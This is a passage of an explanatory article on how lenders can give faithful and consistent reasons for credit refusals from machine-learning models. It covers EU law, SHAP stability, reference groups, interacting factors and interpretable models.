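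The Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Giving her a complex formula, or describing every step of the computation, would not be enough, because she could not follow it. It could be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. In the invented loan model, the lender could tell the refused applicant that it would have approved her if she had owed 10,000 dollars instead of 30,000.

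The whole model, which is the most faithful explanation possible, therefore fails the Court's test because nobody could understand it. But a simpler explanation still has to describe what the firm "actually applied", and an average over models the firm never used seems unlikely to do that.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system, such as a lender, must provide the explanation. The right covers decisions that rely on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already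 provide one. The GDPR right in the Austrian case concerned automated decisions, so in lending Article 86 will probably matter most when an employee makes the decision with the help of a score.

Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, on which Article 86 depends, so a lender should check the current consolidated text before relying on that date. Article 86 does not require explanations to be consistent.

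### The case for consistent reasons

There are good arguments for consistency even where the law doesn't mention it. A lender that uses different attribution methods for different applicants is not treating them equally. A regulator's examiner who can't reproduce the reasons in a refusal letter can't tell whether they describe the model or result from random sampling or someone's later choice. An applicant can only contest a reason if the lender stands by it. If she proves that a debt on her credit report belongs to someone else, and the lender then gives a different reason for the same refusal, her effort was wasted.

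Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier research on a related danger, that a company can use the ambiguity of explanations to choose the ones that are hardest to contest. A lender with several defensible lists of reasons could pick the one least likely to cause trouble.

These arguments support a fixed procedure for choosing reasons more than a fixed list of reasons. The lender can apply the same method to everyone, and an examiner can repeat it, while two people whom the model treated differently can still receive different reasons.

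### Reasons from retrained models

Lin and Wang measured how much SHAP rankings vary when a lender retrains its model. They trained 100 versions of a model that predicts credit card defaults, using data on 30,000 accounts in Taiwan and changing only the random seed. The versions were almost equally accurate. The chance that a version rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter was between 77.4 and 78.1 per cent. Lin and Wang then ranked 79 features in each version by total SHAP score.

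| Feature | Rank in the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 |
| Payment two months late in September | 2nd in 93, 1st or 3rd in the rest |
| Amount paid in August | Anywhere from 4th to 9th |
| Use of revolving credit in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Payment eight months late in April | 79th in all 100 |

The most and least important features hardly changed rank, while those in the middle changed most. Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.9775. A value this high is still consistent with a typical (root-mean-square) difference of about five places between two models' ranks for the same feature.

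These rankings cover the whole dataset, but a notice concerns one person, and a feature ranked thirtieth overall may be the main reason for that person's refusal. Lin and Wang also split each month's repayment status into separate yes-or-no features. One of these, use of revolving credit in August, probably overlaps with the same feature for July and September, so models could easily substitute one for another. Grouping the related features would probably make the rankings more stable.

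Lin and Wang advise extra scrutiny before a lender puts a highly ranked but unstable feature in a notice. This is sensible if the lender checks the feature against its deployed model. But a lender that drops the feature just for being unstable could break the law. If the deployed model rejected an applicant mainly because of that feature, the lender has to disclose it, regardless of the other 99 models' results.

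### Selecting reasons with baseline Shapley

In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed a method for choosing reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues use the method as their case study. It groups related features into factors that a letter can mention, such as credit history, and then chooses an approved profile as the reference input. It uses baseline Shapley, the version of SHAP that compares an applicant with a single profile, to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors. The factors with the largest contributions become the stated reasons.

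For a traditional scorecard, this is equivalent to a method that the CFPB accepts. A scorecard gives the applicant *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) points for each factor *j* and adds them up. Since the factors don't interact, the order in which they switch makes no difference. Averaged over reference people at or slightly above the pass mark, factor *j* contributes

$$C_j(x)=\bar g_j-g_j(x_j)$$

to the applicant's shortfall, where *ḡ*ⱼ is the average number of points those people received for the factor. Ranking factors by this quantity is exactly the first method in the official interpretation. In a model where factors interact, however, a factor has no points of its own, so the legal text gives no direct answer.

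#### When two factors count only together

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an applicant whose short credit history and high utilization (the share of her available credit that she uses) together add 4 to her risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley switches the factors one at a time and assigns the 4 points to whichever of the pair switches second. Each gets 4 in half the orders and 0 in the other half, for an average of 2.

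| Factor | Baseline Shapley contribution | Fall in risk score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help her more. If her credit report had the wrong utilization figure, nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it.

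Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also has problems. The effects in the last column add up to 13.5, although the gap is 9.5, because the joint effect is counted twice. The ranking would also leave out both factors if the model added the 4 points when *either* was bad, as with the missed payment and the default in the earlier example. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice are sometimes a reason not to divide joint effects, but they don't supply an alternative rule.

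A lender can often avoid the choice. In this example it could list all four factors, which the official interpretation does not discourage. If there were more factors, it could treat the two interacting factors as a unit and list both in the letter. The pair would receive the full 4 points and rank first, whether the penalty required both factors or only one. This works only for small groups, because a letter listing six or seven factors as a group would no longer be specific.

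### Choosing the reference input

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, since the notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her. The Wells Fargo illustration uses a much stronger profile, with each feature at a favourable 75th percentile. An applicant compared with that profile may appear to fall short even on factors where she was good enough to qualify.

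Requiring the reference to be near the threshold still doesn't determine which reason to give. In the invented loan model, the refused applicant earns 40,000 dollars, owes 30,000 and scores 4. Everyone in this table scores exactly 7, the minimum for approval.

| Reference person | Contribution of the applicant's income | Contribution of her debt |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 70,000 dollars, owes 20,000 | −3 | 0 |
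| Earns 35,000 dollars, owes 10,000 | +0.75 | −3.75 |

The applicant's only problem is her income when she is compared with the first person, and her debt when she is compared with the second. If the lender averages over a group of people like these two, the main reason is income when more than 60 per cent of the group resemble the first person, and debt when fewer do.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often this happens with gradient-boosted trees, ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They simulated credit records, refused the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. In one version they picked the 50 at random, and in the other they picked those the model's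 trees sorted most similarly to the refused applicant.

Comparing refused applicants with similar people instead of random people changed the main reason for refusal for 32 per cent of them. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the comparison group fixed and refitted the model with different boosting software, the main reason changed for only 3 to 6 per cent. A lender could therefore test its model's stability carefully and still miss the much larger variation caused by the choice of comparison group.

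One simulated applicant had a payment more than 90 days late and was using 53 per cent of her available credit.

| | Random people who just passed | Similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of credit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Had a payment at least 30 days late | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of her late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of her revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
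| Contribution of the length of her credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Positive contributions count against her. The notice would omit revolving credit under the first comparison and list it first under the second. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large, but the contributions in each column fully account for the difference in score.

In the random comparison, her credit history of more than 24 years also counts against her, because long histories in the simulation raise the risk for people who use much of their credit. She would be puzzled to see "length of credit history" on a refusal letter, but the lender would have to include it if it was a principal reason, just as it would have to disclose the age of a car.

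The official interpretation most clearly supports comparing a refused applicant with a broad group of people who just passed, because the first method it accepts doesn't limit that group to people similar to the applicant. A lender that used only similar people would have to show that its results were substantially like those of an accepted method, which may be hard if the two groups give different main reasons for a third of refusals. However, someone with a serious late payment may learn more from a comparison with people who got loans despite having one.

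Using a fixed comparison group also makes the reasons more consistent between similar applicants. Each contribution is an average of differences between two model scores, so if a small change in the application changes each of those scores by at most ε, it changes each contribution by at most 2ε. This protection is weaker if each applicant has her own comparison group, because similar applicants may then be compared with different people.

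Sudjianto and Burakov also warn against giving a factor as a reason just because it predicts default. They define the conditional weight of evidence as the change in the log odds of default when a lender that knows every other factor learns the remaining one. For example, if learning someone's revolving credit details raises her probability of default from 10 to 20 per cent, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, which is 0.81 on the log scale. This measures information about the borrower, while an adverse action reason has to explain the model's score. When they averaged this weight over every order of learning the factors, instalment debt supplied 0.12 units of evidence for the refused applicants but accounted for only 0.03 of their score gap.

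### A procedure for lenders

1. Choose the reference group, record the justification and use the same rule for everyone.
2. Remove rerun noise from the calculation.
3. Test the reasons against the deployed model.
4. Test whether they are consistent between similar applicants and between model versions.
5. Store the model, the application and the reference group with each decision.

The lender should choose the reference group before seeing which reasons that group would produce. Otherwise, it could pick the group that gave the most convenient reasons.

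If the model has only a few factors, the lender can then remove rerun noise completely by evaluating every combination of factors against everyone in the comparison group. Six factors give 64 combinations, so comparing an applicant with all of the roughly 2,500 people who narrowly passed in a simulated run would take about 160,000 model evaluations, a modest load for a tree ensemble. In Sudjianto and Burakov's experiment on real home equity data, the group contained only 45 to 76 people. With a group that small, the lender should also check how often the reasons change when some of its members are left out.

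Related fields have to switch together. Utilization, for instance, is the balance divided by the credit limit, so changing it alone would create an impossible record. But the lender can't tell from a large combined contribution which of the three fields to put in the letter. It has to decide that separately, by comparing the applicant's figures with the reference group's.

To test a notice's accuracy, the lender first establishes whether the model, an automatic rule or an employee refused the applicant. If it was the model, the lender replaces each factor, and then each pair of factors, with reference values and records the change in score. The lender should review any notice that omits a factor with a larger effect than one it lists. In the four-factor example, this would flag the notice that listed inquiries, worth 2.5, and omitted utilization, worth 4.

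The lender shouldn't rely on a measure that its own selection method optimises. Shanklin and colleagues proved that choosing the factors with the largest baseline Shapley contributions always gives the best possible score on one version of faithfulness correlation.

The consistency test comes after the accuracy test, because only the accuracy test can show whether a difference between two notices is an error. If two similar applicants receive different reasons, both notices may be right, so the lender needs to check how the model responds to changes in each application.

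After retraining a model, the lender should use the same rule to choose a new reference group, because the old group would include people whom the new model refuses. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, only 78 to 87 per cent of the reference people who narrowly passed under one model also passed under models fitted with other software.

### A failure on each side

Suppose a lender wants the reasons it gives refused applicants to stay the same when it retrains its model. It averages each feature's contribution over ten equally accurate models, including the one it deployed, and gives each refused applicant only the feature with the largest average. For one applicant, the models disagree about which features counted against her.

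| Factor | Each of the nine other models | Deployed model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 3 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Number of open accounts | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 |

The deployed model rejected the applicant mainly because of her open accounts, but the lender's letter gives her credit history as the reason. The lender has therefore omitted a principal reason for the decision. Repeating the calculation would not reveal this, because the lender or an examiner would get the same reason each time. If some of the accounts belong to another person with a similar name, the applicant has no reason to look for the mistake.

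Another lender uses only its deployed model but draws a new reference person for each letter. The applicant in the invented loan model gets a letter that lists her income as the reason. She asks for another copy, and the new one lists her debt instead. Both letters accurately explain the 3-point gap between her and someone who barely passed, but she can't tell which reason to dispute and may suspect that the lender is making them up.

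The second lender can solve its problem without losing any accuracy by fixing the reference group, storing it with the decision and producing every copy from the same record. If it has since retrained its model, it still has to use the version it used to refuse her.

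## Serving developers, applicants and auditors from the same model

A lender with one credit model has to explain it to its developers, refused applicants and outside auditors. The lender could give them all one attribution that compromises between stability and faithfulness, or prepare a different explanation for each group. It could also choose a model whose faithful attributions are already stable.

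### One attribution for everyone

The best reason to use a single attribution is that everyone sees the same scores. An applicant who reads the audit report finds the scores that were in her letter, and the lender can't give each group whichever explanation suits the lender. The lender also has only one set of scores to compute and check.

Tadesse and colleagues provide a principled way to compute such a compromise, which they call property-optimised explanations. They treat the attribution scores as unknowns and choose the ones that minimise a weighted sum of losses:

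$$E^{*}=\arg\min_{E}\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal L_i(E;f).$$

Each loss measures how badly the explanation violates one property. The loss for faithfulness can be the squared distance between the explanation and the gradient, and the loss for input stability can be the squared difference between the explanations of similar inputs. The weights λ determine how much each property counts.

Take the two people on either side of the 20,000-dollar mark in the invented loan model, who both earn 40,000 dollars. Another 5,000 dollars of debt would cost the one who owes 20,100 nothing. At the exact slope, it would cost the one who owes 19,900 2 points. If their explanations are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the loss is

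$$(e_1-0)^2+(e_2-2)^2+w\,(e_1-e_2)^2,$$

where *w* is the weight on stability. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$e_1=\frac{2w}{1+2w},\qquad e_2=\frac{2+2w}{1+2w}.$$

| Points per 5,000 dollars of debt | Owes 20,100 dollars | Owes 19,900 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *w* = 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| *w* = 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Actual average effect of paying off 10,000 dollars | 1.98 | 2.00 |

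With *w* = 1, the gap between the two explanations shrinks from 2 to 2/3, and no other pair of scores with so small a gap is closer to the exact slopes. (Tadesse and colleagues count each pair of inputs twice, so their equivalent weight is 0.5.)

SmoothGrad does not guarantee this. For the function *x*³, whose gradient is 3*x*², SmoothGrad gives 3*x*² + 3σ². More noise raises every attribution by the same amount, so the attributions differ as much as before and are all less faithful. For the exponential function, SmoothGrad multiplies every attribution by the same factor, which makes them less stable and less faithful. Tadesse and colleagues observed both effects in their experiments.

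But even an optimal compromise can be wrong for everyone. A developer asking about very small changes needs the exact slopes, 0 and 2. The two applicants need the bottom row, because paying off 10,000 dollars would raise their scores to 7.96 and 8.04 and get them both the loan. With *w* = 1, they would expect scores of only 5.33 and 6.71 and might not pay off the debt. Raising *w* doesn't help, since both explanations approach 1. The loss measures distance from the slope, but the applicants need the effect of a 10,000-dollar change. The lender could define faithfulness by that effect instead, but the result would then mislead the developer.

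Tadesse and colleagues designed the weights so that people could adjust them for each task. A single compromise makes sense only if developers, applicants and auditors all need the same claim about the model and differ in how much variation they can tolerate.

### A different explanation for each group

The lender can answer each group's question accurately by giving each a separate explanation. The developer gets unsmoothed attributions, the applicant learns which changes would lead to approval, and the auditor sees results from many applicants. These explanations can differ without contradicting one another.

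Having several methods also makes it easier for the lender to pick the most convenient result. Suppose it has 20 defensible combinations of method, settings and reference input, and each has a 90 per cent chance of listing a feature that the lender would rather not mention. The lender needs only one list that omits the feature, and if the combinations were independent, the chance of getting at least one would be 88 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because related methods often give similar lists.

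Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that people often face this choice. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on a neural network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has 7.

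In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose a common version of SHAP 67 per cent of the time and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input 7 per cent of the time. In about a third of cases they cited a method's theory or how recently it was published, and in another third they said one explanation matched their intuition better. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and only two suggested measuring fidelity.

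The way people chose between these explanations is worrying, even though disagreement doesn't prove that any of them was wrong. Someone who prefers the explanation that matches her intuition will tend to discard the surprising one, which may reveal a bug or a forbidden feature, even if nobody intends to mislead.

#### When the lender and the applicant want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when the provider of an explanation has a reason to mislead. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute over a refused loan. Developers want the most informative explanation they can get, but a lender that expects a complaint would prefer one that the applicant can't contest.

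They argue that a lender can influence an explanation through its choice of method, settings, model and reference data, without openly manipulating anything. On German Credit, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. In an artificial example with two population groups, changing the reference data from one group to everyone moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

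Bordt and colleagues argue that giving an examiner access to the model doesn't make the lender's explanations useful. She can check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model only if she can submit applications and see the decisions. But then she can test the decisions for discrimination directly, using her own data, and ignore the explanations. They also believe that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so even with the source code and training data, she could not tell which of several reasonable explanations was correct.

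Their argument is convincing for audits. An auditor should design her own tests and treat anything the lender supplies as a lead at most. The argument is less convincing for explanations that make a specific claim. "You would qualify if you owed 10,000 dollars" is either true or false of the deployed model, and an examiner can check it with one query, even though "you were refused because of your debt" may have no single correct reading. Applicants can't query the model, and lenders are still legally required to give them reasons, so the letters remain necessary even if auditors don't need them.

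A lender can therefore defend separate explanations if others can test the claim in each one and the lender fixes the method, settings and reference input in advance, as it should for refusal notices.

### A model for which the conflict is small

The lender can also change the model instead of the explanations, because a robust model's explanations are already robust.

#### Training for stable rankings

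*Training for Stable Explanation for Free* introduces R2ET, which trains a neural network so that small changes to an input don't alter its top *k* features. If *Iᵢ* is the gradient for feature *i*, and the features are numbered from most to least important, R2ET minimises

$$\mathbb E_x\Bigl[L_{\text{cls}}-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\,\sum_{j>k}\bigl(I_i(x)-I_j(x)\bigr)+\lambda_2\lVert H(x)\rVert\Bigr].$$

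The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second rewards a wide gap between the top features and the rest, and the third penalises curvature, which makes gradients change from one input to the next. If the gradients of two features differ by 0.3, and this difference can change by at most 2 per unit change in the input, then no input change smaller than 0.15 can reverse their order.

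The experiments measured what percentage of the top eight features stayed in the top eight after an attack that changed the input but not the prediction. This table gives the results for three tabular datasets: Adult (incomes), Bank (bank customers) and COMPAS.

| Training method | Adult, gradient | Bank, gradient | COMPAS, gradient | Adult, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
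| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 54.0 |
| R2ET without the curvature term | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 57.3 |
| Ordinary, with rounded ReLU units | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 63.9 |

Full R2ET made gradient rankings more stable on two of the three datasets and slightly less stable on Bank. Smoothing the ReLU units alone did better than full R2ET on all three. With integrated gradients, every alternative was less stable than ordinary training on Adult, so a lender can't assume that stability under one explanation method will carry over to another.

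The measured loss of accuracy was small. The ordinary model's chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one was 0.87 on Adult, 0.64 on Bank and 0.83 on COMPAS, and the comparison included only alternatives that scored at least 0.86, 0.63 and 0.83 respectively. The results therefore show that stability can improve within those limits, but not that R2ET always stays within them. R2ET also needs two extra backward passes through the network per training step.

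#### Models with guaranteed stability

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) guarantee a different kind of stability. They treat an explanation as a set of selected features and call it stable if adding other features to the set doesn't change the model's prediction. For this guarantee, they replace the model with an average of its predictions over many copies of the input. Each copy keeps any given feature with probability λ and otherwise sets it to zero.

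If the smoothed model sees only the selected features and gives its top two classes probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the prediction is certain to survive the addition of up to

$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}$$

features. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and λ = 1/4, *r* is 1.2, so the guarantee covers one added feature. With λ = 1/8 it covers two, provided the probabilities stay the same. But a credit model with 20 features would then see an average of only 2.5 of them in each copy.

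Stronger guarantees therefore reduce accuracy. Xue and colleagues describe the overall loss as small, but accuracy fell much more for ResNet50, a convolutional image network, than for two transformers. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, however, concludes that the heavy smoothing needed for these guarantees significantly reduces accuracy.

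Jin and colleagues propose testing the existing model instead. They add random sets of up to *r* features to the explanation and record how often the prediction survives. To estimate that rate to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, they need

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, or 738 for a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence. This doesn't change the model, so it costs no accuracy. They also found that milder smoothing, which keeps at least half the features on average, generally improved stability with little loss of accuracy.

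Both papers tested their methods on images and short texts, and the methods would need adapting for credit decisions. Setting a patch of an image to zero hides it, but setting an applicant's debt to zero makes her look like a better borrower. The guarantees also don't ensure that similar applicants receive similar explanations.

#### Models simple enough to read

An inherently interpretable model has a structure people can follow directly, such as a short decision tree, a scorecard or a linear formula. With the earlier linear score, 2 × income − 3 × debt, developers, applicants and auditors could all work from the same two weights, and the lender would have no choice of explanation method to exploit.

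Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator who wants to give lenders no discretion would have to forbid black-box models and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. The models Krishna and colleagues trained for their comparison provide a small test of this.

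| Model | Accuracy on German Credit | Accuracy on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74% | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 69% | 83% |
| Random forest | 75% | 82% |
| Neural network | 70% | 84% |

Logistic regression was about as accurate as the best complex model on both datasets. The German Credit test set had only 200 applicants, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3 points. Complex models may also do better with more data. A lender has to measure the difference on its own applications. If it handles 10,000 a year, each percentage point of accuracy means 100 more correct decisions a year.

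Simple models don't remove the problems of correlated features and proxies, and a formula with several hundred terms is no easier to read than a small neural network.

It makes sense for the lender to build the interpretable model first and use its accuracy as the benchmark. A complex model is harder to explain, so there is little reason to use one unless it is clearly more accurate on new applications. If it is, the lender should try the easy ways to make it smoother, then prepare separate explanations for developers, applicants and auditors.

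### What to record

An explanation prepared for one group can easily reach another, for example when an applicant's lawyer obtains a developer's heat map. The lender should therefore keep a record with every explanation it releases. Here are three such records for the invented loan model. Two are about the refused applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $30,000.

| | Developer | Applicant | Auditor |
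|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out why a new 1,000-dollar debt left her score unchanged | Tell her how to get the loan | Check whether the model uses debt |
| Claim | Changes of up to 1,000 dollars in her debt have no effect | She will qualify if she owes 10,000 dollars or less and earns at least 38,000 | Debt affects some applicants' scores |
| Reference input | Her current application | Her current application | Each applicant's own data, with no debt |
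| Faithfulness test | Change her debt by 1,000 dollars in each direction: score stays at 4 | Submit the changed application: score is at least 7.6 | Rescore 1,000 applicants with debts from 0 to 50,000 dollars |
| Spread over reruns | None, because nothing is random | None on this model; approved by 59 of 59 retrained models | Largest effect was 18 to 24 points in five random samples |
| Unfit for | Advice, or showing that the model ignores debt | Stating why the lender refused her | Advising an individual |

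For a method that uses random samples, such as SHAP, the record of how results vary between runs should include the feature rankings as well as the scores. It might show that debt ranked first in 19 of 20 runs.

The lender should store the model version, method and settings, along with any other explanations it computed for the same decision but did not release. Without those other explanations, an examiner can't tell whether the lender picked the most convenient one. She can also use the stored models to test the claims in a random sample of letters.
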